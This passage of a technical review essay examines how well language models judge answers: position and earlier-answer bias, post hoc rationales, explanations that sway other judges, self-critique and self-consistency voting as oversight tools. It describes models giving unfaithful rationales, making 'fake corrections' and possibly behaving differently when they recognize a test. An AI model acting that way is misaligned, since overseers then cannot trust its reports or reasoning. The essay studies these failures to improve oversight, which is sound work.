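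Those 165 comparisons produce 330 rationales, of which 33 mention the model's earlier answer. The others cite the content, which was the same in both prompts and so can't explain why the verdict changed. In 120 comparisons, the two rationales also contradict each other on a fact, so at least one of them is false. For example, the model writes that biographies give 15 June when its earlier turn contains that date, and 3 July when the dates are swapped. The model wrote all the rationales after its verdicts, so they can't have produced those verdicts. The evidence supports the view that the earlier turn often decided the model's choice and that the model rationalized it post hoc.

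The experimenter then runs the same prompts with the reasons first. Suppose *d* rises to 1.10 and *t* falls to 0.35. The fall of 0.44 in *t* is larger than its margin of error of about 0.23, so reasoning before the verdict weakened the influence of the earlier answer. This doesn't show that the reasons are faithful, which the experimenter can test by moving them into the masked prompt and seeing whether they still lead to the same verdict.

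### How many pairs, and how many repeats

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a model favours one slot 60% of the time or has no preference. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the number of independent verdicts required is:

((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a preference of 55% would take about four times as many verdicts, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

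In a swap test, only the pairs whose verdict changes show which slot the model favours. If 60% of the changes favour one slot, the experimenter needs about 194 changed pairs to detect the preference. The median judge in Norman and colleagues' study changed 17% of its verdicts on JudgeBench, and at that rate the experimenter would need about 1,140 pairs in total. Fewer should be enough if order affects verdicts more when a model judges between its own conflicting answers.

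Repeating a few questions many times is no substitute for asking more questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that a Qwen3 judge made almost the same errors each time it voted on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, with a correlation *ρ* of 0.94 to 0.97. For estimating a rate across questions, *m* repeats of one question give as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent verdicts. With a correlation of 0.95, ten repeats are equivalent to 1.05 independent verdicts, so 20 questions asked ten times each would give 200 verdicts but only about as much information as 21 independent ones. Usami and colleagues stress that two orders of the same pair are not independent samples either.

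Repeats instead test whether a particular verdict is stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran two OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The study estimates that a single run matches the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and that reaching 95% takes 11 runs. The study shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias may account for some of this variation. An experimenter can separate position bias from random variation by repeating each prompt with the answers in a fixed order.

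Random changes tend to concentrate on a few close cases. On comparisons where Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ever changed its verdict, two of its runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A practical plan is to run every prompt three to five times, then add runs for the pairs whose verdicts vary.

### Reading the results

The conclusion depends on the verdicts, the rationales and a direct test of the stated reasons:

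| Effect of the cue on verdicts | What the rationales cite | Test of the stated reasons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero, with a narrow margin, while correctness has a clear effect | Specific content | Changing that content changes the verdict | Content-driven and faithful |
| Clear | The cue, mainly where it changed the verdict | The verdict returns to normal without the cue | Cue-driven and admitted |
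| Clear | Content, without the cue | The same reasons do not reproduce the verdict without the cue | Cue-driven and rationalized |
| Uncertain, or the tests disagree | Anything | Unclear | Undecided |

"Close to zero" must be defined before the experiment starts, for example as a change of less than five percentage points. A result that is just not statistically significant belongs in the last row, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. If a model's verdicts follow the content but changing its stated reasons has no effect, the model also belongs in the last row, because something else in the content may have decided the verdict.

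Each conclusion applies to one cue and one type of question. The same model could openly defer to its earlier answer, rationalize the effect of the slot, and judge arithmetic answers on their merits.

### Verdicts that the software misreads

Errors in reading the replies can be mistaken for bias. An early version of Rastogi's program for reading them had an error rate of 17.1%. In one case the model opened with option E and then explained why it had ruled out A, and the program recorded A. The program also recognized only four letters, although some questions had six options. Rastogi found these errors by comparing the program with an independent rule, and the corrected version agreed with that rule on all 10,038 replies.

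Impossible totals can also be a sign of a grading error. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small model appeared to answer all 200 questions correctly at first, because the program searched each grade for the word "CORRECT" and also found it inside "INCORRECT". The researchers had stored the replies, so they could grade them again without rerunning the model.

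Missing verdicts can distort results just as much. In one experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, the software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were unreadable, mostly because they reached the length limit before the verdict. If software recorded all of these as "A", a judge with no position bias would appear to choose the first slot 62% of the time (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5).

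Long replies lose their verdicts only when the reasons come first, so this error could also create a false difference between the two formats. The experimenter should compare the share of unreadable replies in every cell of the design. Ayyagari almost eliminated the problem by making the judges put the verdict in a separate field after the explanation. Usami and colleagues excluded any judge with more than 1% invalid output, including one that chose the right answer 98% of the time.

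The probability of the first letter is not a safe substitute for the written verdict. Rastogi found that the two measures sometimes pointed in opposite directions. The probabilities were never usable for one reasoning model, because its replies always began with reasoning.

### Conflicts that come mostly from hard questions

A model contradicts itself most often when it is least certain. If it splits evenly between two dates, two randomly chosen answers conflict half the time. If it gives one date in 95% of attempts and another in 5%, they conflict only 9.5% of the time. An experimenter who simply collects conflicts will get about five times as many from the first question as from the second, and will probably overestimate how much cues matter in general.

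The 100 answers from the start of the experiment show when this has happened. The experimenter can group the pairs by how evenly the model splits, as in the swap test, then take similar numbers from each group and report each group's coefficients separately. Grouping by the verdicts instead would be circular. For example, *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports 2.9% unstable verdicts on easy questions and 23.6% on hard ones, but it defined hard questions as those with unstable verdicts.

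### Grading by another model

When there are thousands of replies, another model usually checks whether each rationale mentions a cue or contradicts another rationale. This model may share the biases under study, especially if it comes from the same developer as the model being tested. It should be given the rationale without the slot, the turn or the expected result.

Human checks need to cover each kind of label. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in models, had humans check 100 examples of each label its grader assigned, and they agreed with at least 98.5% in every set. In *ATOD* (2026), which tests assistants on multi-step tasks, overall agreement was 94.0%, but it fell to 81.6% on whether an unprompted suggestion was helpful. A grader for conflicting answers could be reliable at spotting the words "as I said earlier" but poor at deciding whether a reason would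 fit either answer.

The experimenter should also compare the grader's error rates across cells. Errors that are equally common in every cell usually make a real difference harder to detect. But if the grader misses more mentions of the cue in one format than in the other, the formats can appear to differ when they don't.

### Models that recognize the test

A prompt with two contradictory answers, a neutral request to choose and a strict reply format looks like a test. A model that recognizes the test may judge more carefully than usual or write the kind of rationale it expects the tester to want. NAAIMES recommends reporting any remarks a model makes about being tested, but warns that a model may recognize a test without saying so.

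A second set of prompts can have an ordinary user paste in the two answers while working on something else, such as a birthday list, and ask which date to use. If the coefficients differ from those in the formal version, the formal results may not apply to ordinary use. Matching coefficients are reassuring but not conclusive, since the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

### Published guidance on judge audits

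Several documents from 2026 recommend parts of this design. Norman and colleagues propose five checks before relying on a model as a judge: correcting its agreement with human labels for chance, swapping the order of the answers, repeating each judgment at least three times with stored replies disabled, using at least two different test sets, and checking for position bias whenever the repeated verdicts agree almost perfectly. Yang, Hou and Yang also recommend keeping records that let others find software errors, including the raw replies, the number of replies the software could read, and the rule for handling the rest. Both lists are about verdicts, so an experiment on rationales needs its own checks as well.

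The NAAIMES guidance builds on a draft that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. It advises calculating the sample size in advance, validating model graders against human labels and keeping complete logs. It also treats preregistration, fixing the methods before collecting data, as best practice. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, and most of this experiment is of the second kind. Preregistration is still especially useful here because the design produces many coefficients, and an experimenter who looked at all of them could easily find one that seemed significant by chance.

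## What this means for self-critique as oversight

In self-critique, a model makes much the same judgment as in that experiment, but an overseer or a training program then acts on the result. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced the same year, a model criticizes its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Training then teaches the model to give the rewritten answer directly. Newer methods apply the idea to reasoning. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), for example, trains models on critiques they wrote of their own work.

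If nobody else checks the answer, self-critique depends on three assumptions: that the model judges answers better than it produces them, that it judges an answer the same way whether or not it wrote it, and that the critique contains the actual reasons for its judgment. None of these assumptions holds reliably, although reasoning models have largely overcome one of the ways authorship affects judgment.

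### Whether models judge better than they answer

In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), which reviews this work, concludes that models have more trouble finding an error than repairing it.

Jiang and colleagues found that models rarely gained by choosing among their own answers. They also repeated several tests of Self-Refine, a method in which a model comments on its own output and revises it. Depending on the task, the models preferred the revised version in 46.5% to 58.7% of cases. When the task was to write a sentence containing given keywords, the revisions often ignored the feedback and only made the sentence longer, yet the score kept rising. A higher score after self-critique therefore doesn't prove that the critique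 caused it.

Two older models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, gained 4 to 6 percentage points by choosing among their own answers on two sets of factual questions. Their developers first trained them to fill in missing text rather than predict the next token. That may explain the difference, but their training data differed too, and Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions.

Recent results are still mixed. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) reports modest gains from self-reflection on one set of medical questions but little benefit or some harm on two others. More rounds of reflection did not reliably help.

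*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty and by how many of a model's sampled answers were right. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of the answers were wrong and often did harm when at least half were right. A model that changed its answers at random would produce a similar pattern, because a change can't hurt a wrong answer or improve a right one. The hard questions are better evidence of real judgment, because reflection helped even when three quarters of the sampled answers were already right and did harm only when all of them were. An overseer would still struggle to use this result, since deciding when to ask for reflection requires knowing how often the model is right.

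### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then check it before they reply. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark every point where the reasoning reached an answer. They counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

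More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure overstates the problem, because a model should confirm a first answer that is right. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time and reflection adds two percentage points, it has fixed a net one in ten of its errors. The study also leaves out mistakes that a model catches before its first answer, so it doesn't rule out that checking helps earlier in the reasoning.

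Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on solutions that contained between one and six successive answers. Training on six answers instead of one raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from reflection afterward. Training on examples of checking seems to have improved the models' problem solving more than their self-correction.

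*FoE* (2026) examined how reasoning models handle errors in the solutions they write after their first. In 64.2% of cases, the model made what the study calls a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing to reason from the same mistake. In another 31.1%, it refused to correct the error. Real corrections were much more common in first solutions. An overseer who skims the reasoning for signs of checking would also find them in fake corrections.

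*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* reports that training can improve reflection, but its method needs known correct answers to filter the critiques. This makes the method hardest to apply where an overseer has no other way to check the answer. The smallest models also gained little, and according to the paper, trained models may start correcting steps that were already valid.

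### The same mistake in the model's turn and the user's

A model may also miss an error because the error is in its own turn. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the blind spot as:

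1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The model was not asked to check its own turn for errors, so this rate doesn't measure how often a requested self-critique would fail. It continued writing after an error in its own turn, whereas after an error in the user's message it was replying to someone who had just stated something false. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the position of the turn. The experiment by Khullar and colleagues is closer to requested self-critique because it asked for a rating, and models still rated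 code less accurately in their own turns than in a fresh context.

The models usually had the ability to correct the planted errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for training models to follow instructions, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model text reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. The blind spot on planted errors therefore seems to come largely from training and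 to be removable with newer methods.

Errors that models really made are harder to fix this way. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own output and presented them in a user's message. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of those corrections may come from having a second attempt at the question, and the experiment would need a control that simply asks the question again to rule this out. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the errors that models had the knowledge to catch, since a model can miss an error twice and still have that knowledge.

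*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) also suggests that authorship matters less than knowledge in some settings. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 61.7% of the same kind of answers when it acted as a separate judge that could see the reasoning. Qwen3-32B accepted 79.5% in the first role and 83.9% in the second. Only 36.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 45.9% of Qwen3-32B's were correct, so both models accepted far too many in either role.

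### Explanations that sway the next judge

A model's rationale often omits what produced its verdict, as the tests with date labels and planted hints showed. The problem is worse when another judge reads the rationale. For example, a model might choose 15 June because that date appeared first, but write that biographies support it. The next judge then sees apparent evidence for 15 June and doesn't know that the order decided the first verdict.

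Tu and colleagues tested how reasoning affects judges by showing them answers with and without the reasoning that had led to them. Qwen3-8B answered a set of factual questions and got only 23.2% right. When it judged its own answers, it accepted about half of the wrong ones without seeing the reasoning and 86% when the reasoning was included.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning more critically. Its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 29% to 8%, but its rejection of right answers rose from 9% to 44%. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B, every judge accepted more answers, including the stronger ones.

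The judges also responded to how well the reasoning read. When the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. When the statements came at the end, it fell only to 39.2%. The statements had no bearing on whether the answer was right, although a judge could reasonably distrust a rambling source. All the judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, which may have made them rely more on such impressions.

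Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, isolated the effect of an explanation by keeping each answer fixed. Their 14 judges assessed 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and several kinds of explanation for them. The plain justifications were post hoc in the literal sense, because the model wrote them for an existing answer without access to its earlier reasoning. The average rejection rates were:

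| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, about as much as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques did. So a rationale can mislead a judge even if it isn't meant to manipulate. Vague text that would fit any answer didn't have this effect, and reasoning copied from a different question made judges more likely to reject the answer. The judges were evidently responding to support for the particular answer.

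The explanations made judges more willing to accept answers but did not clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong. On average, judges rejected about 29 wrong answers, down from about 41, and accepted about 73 right answers, up from about 64. Overall accuracy therefore dropped by less than two points, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss most of the change.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, while the open models' rejection rate fell by about 20 points. Knowing the subject didn't fully protect judges from persuasive arguments. On a set of easy questions that they answered correctly 93.2% of the time, such arguments reduced their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

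Changing the prompt helped somewhat. In a test of ten judges, telling them to decide conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter, and making them answer the question first increased it by about an eighth. The effects varied by model. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's.

### Faults that someone else can check

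The best argument for self-critique is that a critique can be useful even if it gives a false account of how the model reached its verdict. Suppose a model chooses 15 June over 3 July for no good reason, then writes that a named biography gives 15 June. An overseer can check the biography, and if the date is there, it doesn't matter that the model added the reference afterwards. The same applies to a complaint that a function crashes on an empty list, because anyone can run the function and see.

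Saunders's critiques directed human readers to possible flaws in a summary, and the readers could compare the summary with the original text. This use of self-critique requires a model that finds some real faults and reviewers with enough time to deal with false alarms, but it doesn't require a faithful rationale or even a reliable verdict.

When a model reports no fault in its answer, the overseer has no specific flaw to check. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques. A report of no fault may therefore mean that the answer is right, that the model cannot recognize the error, or that it recognized the error but didn't report it.

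If a judge tends to accept whatever sounds plausible, its objections deserve more attention than its approval. The average rates from Cai and colleagues illustrate this. If half of all answers are right, an answer that a judge with these rates accepts is right 57% of the time without an explanation and 55% with a plain justification. An answer that it rejects is wrong 65% of the time without an explanation and 70% with one. These judges were assessing images, and some were small models, so the exact figures won't apply elsewhere.

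### Judging safety research without an answer key

Checking a critique is much harder when experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. AI safety research is an important example, because developers hope to automate part of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

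Before the discussions, even the expert researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. On the selected pairs, the team estimates that other experts would agree with the chosen preference 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's margin of error was about 10 points, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is uncertain.

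The order of the proposals affected the verdicts here too. Swapping them moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower. Allowing more reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved in both of the formats the researchers tried.

The models' rationales helped reveal one mistake. Some pairs contained two proposals written for the same research question, and the judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. Their rationales suggested that they had still based 42% of their predictions on this for such pairs, compared with 5% for other pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points. The stated reason apparently pointed to a real cause, which the researchers confirmed by changing the prompt.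 The result comes from only 18 pairs.

Most of these models were not judging their own work, because Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the proposals. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer to self-critique. Six models read recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments, predicted whether each would succeed and ranked them. A separate system then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and three models assessed the results.

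The agents' first choices matched the assessors' favourites more often than random picks did. However, Kanke could not show that these choices were better than the experiments the agents had written first. The agents may have written their best idea first, or they may have ranked an experiment highest because it came first. Having them rank the same experiments in shuffled order in a fresh context would help separate these explanations.

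The agents had no measurable advantage in predicting the outcomes of the experiments they had devised. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the registered plans, did about as well. Models also judged which experiments were valuable, so the study cannot show whether human experts would have agreed with the agents' rankings.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

Outside checks have the strongest support. Jiang and colleagues note that models can improve their answers when given feedback based on the correct answer, and cite work in which models corrected themselves with external tools. A test suite runs the program and a proof checker examines each step of a formal proof, so a persuasive rationale cannot change either result. But these checks cover only what someone has specified. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a valid proof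 can prove a different statement from the one intended. Where a complete check is impossible, an overseer can still ask the model to turn each criticism into something testable.

The next option is a fresh context, which removes the influence of the earlier turn but cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. Its benefit varies widely. It clearly helped in the code ratings by Khullar and colleagues, but it led models to correct few of their own errors in Tsui's tests, and Tu and colleagues found Qwen3-8B about as lenient when it acted as a separate judge. A fresh context is easy to set up, and Kanke's result on forecasts suggests that little may be lost by discarding the original conversation.

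The new context should also leave out the first model's rationale, at least initially. An overseer can have the judge give a verdict on the answers alone, then show it the reasoning and record whether the verdict changes. Stronger judges can still use the reasoning, which sometimes helps them, and the overseer can see when an explanation has swayed them. If the judge accepts a wrong-looking answer only after reading the explanation, a person should check the explanation's claims.

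The evidence for using a different model as the judge is weaker. Roytburg and colleagues found that most of a model's apparent preference for its own wrong answers remained when another model had written the answers. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, explanations from GPT-5.4 mini also swayed judge models from other developers. Explanations from Gemini 3 Flash, used in their place, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by almost the same amount, 12.4 points.

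A stronger judge can help, as the contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-8B suggests, but its ability may then matter more than its independence. The most capable model has no stronger judge. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems could reduce the blind spot by passing one agent's output to another as outside input. A second copy of the same model would work, because the error would no longer be in the judging model's own turn.

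## What this means for checking answers by their agreement

A developer can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, instead of asking the model which of its answers is right. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. The model reasons its way to an answer separately each time, and an ordinary program counts the answers. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points with no additional training.

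Self-consistency counts answers without having the model judge them or justify a choice, so the biases that affect judging can't affect the count. But it needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. It also can't settle a single conflicting pair, because one vote for 15 June and one for 3 July is a tie.

### When the model picks from its own samples

Programs can't easily count votes among summaries or essays. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead put all of a model's samples, usually eight, into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. Because the model is again judging its own answers, position bias and the other judging biases can return.

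Chen and colleagues argue that it is easier to see which answer agrees with the others than which is right. Their results support this. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% when it picked from its own samples, 90.4% when a program picked the most common answer, and 82.9% with a random pick. On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions about common misconceptions, letting the model pick raised the share of truthful answers from about 62% to 68%.

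To test for position bias, Chen and colleagues shuffled the samples into five random orders. The average GSM8K score was 89.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and they concluded that order had a minimal effect. But this test can miss position bias. A model that always picked the first sample would also score about the same in every order, because shuffling puts a random sample first each time. PaLM 2-L did much better than random picking, so it wasn't simply picking the first sample. Some of its picks could still have changed with the order, as long as the correct answers gained and lost cancelled out. The researchers report only the overall scores, not how often individual picks changed.

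Later studies of similar tasks give reason to check whether the order of the samples affects the model's choice. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between two summaries, and swapping their order reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' picks shifted towards the start of the list as the number of candidates grew. Neither study tested Universal Self-Consistency, but Chen and colleagues found that its accuracy on GSM8K fell when they increased the number of samples to 16. They suggest that the model struggled with the longer prompt or miscounted, but a stronger preference for early samples could also have contributed.

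### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent samples is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Voting over five samples therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, and with enough samples accuracy would approach 100%. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the same five-sample vote would lower accuracy to 32%.

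A model that is right 60% of the time on average is usually much better on some questions than on others. This matters a great deal for voting:

| How often the model is right | One answer | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 68% |
| Always on 60% of questions, never on the rest | 60% | 60% |
| 90% of the time on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 58% |

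In the second row, every sample makes the same mistakes, so voting changes nothing. In the third row, voting fixes most of the occasional errors on the easy questions but removes even more of the occasional right answers on the hard ones.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studied voting on competition mathematics, describes this with the formula that the previous sections used for repeated verdicts. If errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent ones. But the formula can overstate the benefit of voting. The errors in the third row have a correlation of 0.375, so five samples should be worth two independent ones, yet the vote does worse than a single answer. The paper found that it didn't help to give each attempt a different reasoning strategy, which might have made the errors less similar.

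With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Whether it does depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake. If a model gives the right date 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over many dates, voting works very well, but if it gives the same wrong date 50% of the time, voting fails.

### How often models repeat their mistakes

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, compared voting with single answers on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Eight reasoning models answered each question five times. The last column gives their accuracy in a separate run with one answer per question:

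| Model | First of five answers | Majority of five | All five agreed | Separate single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 92.8% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 94.9% | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 98.4% | 92.8% | 97.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 94.5% | 94.9% | 88.9% | 93.2% |
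| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 35.3% | 56.7% |

Ku concludes that the strongest models' errors are deterministic, because they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times on the questions they missed. GPT-5's figures don't entirely fit this, since voting corrected 18 of its roughly 28 wrong first answers. But GPT-5 did almost as well in the separate run without voting. For four of the six stronger models, voting beat the separate run by no more than 0.2 points, so its benefit to them is uncertain.

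Harder questions leave more errors to study. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of its entries. Of those high-agreement answers, 48% were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed with each other less often and were slightly more accurate.

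Some of that agreement came from position bias. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 35%. If the options appear in the same order for every sample, that order can influence all the samples in the same way, even though a program that counts votes has no position bias of its own.

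Samples can repeat a mistake even if they are independent, because a model can favour the same wrong answer on every run. More careful sampling can't remove that preference. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated which wrong answers a model favoured on each question, then simulated independent draws with those preferences. For five open models, the simulated draws reproduced essentially all the agreement seen when the majority was wrong. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, they reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The rest may reflect differences between the participants' prompts.

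Reasoning seems to strengthen such preferences. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If a model gives five wrong dates, four of them 3 July and one 1 January, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, for a score of 0.6. Reasoning raised this score in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems. But with reasoning, the share of problems that the models mostly got wrong also fell by a factor of 2.7. In mathematics, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off.

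*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stay about as common or increase. Voting can also reduce accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), it did so on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond problems for one small model and 65.7% for another. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of Gemini scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single call, because the same misreading of a scene tended to recur.

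Different models share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

### Agreement, truth and honesty

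Agreement shows that a model's answer is stable, but a consistent bias can also produce stable answers, as with the judges that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly while favouring the answer in one position. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which showed that at least two were wrong. If it had learned one wrong date from its training text, it would probably have given that date all three times, and a majority vote would have selected it.

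For the same reason, agreement is weak evidence of honesty. A model trained to give a particular false answer could give it in every sample. Consistent reasons don't prove honesty either, because a model could cite the same published biography every time even if the biography never influenced its choice. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which looks for inconsistencies in models' reasoning, warns that detecting consistency is different from detecting faithfulness.

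Repeating the question within one conversation gives even weaker evidence. Choice-supportive bias makes a model more likely to keep an answer already in its context, so five matching replies may count as only one independent answer.

Still, agreement is somewhat informative. In Ding's data, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was positive for every model and test set, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Stopping once the samples agreed also saved money, since it used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

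### Contradictions without an answer key

The simplest consistency check is to compare a model's answers to the same question. If a model gives two different birthdays for the same person, at least one is wrong, and we can tell without knowing the real date. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) extended this idea to related questions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, so that people could find errors in models whose individual answers are too difficult for them to check.

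Each check has a rule that the true answers must satisfy. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1. GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of question pairs. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Even Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, sometimes gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image.

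A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Finding no contradiction proves much less. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question always passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, although its forecasts are useless.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how many shared errors such a check can miss. They gave pairs of models two opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, the contradiction reveals a shared error. If both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers. It would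 miss the largest share of errors in a model trained to avoid contradictions, because almost all that model's errors would be consistent.

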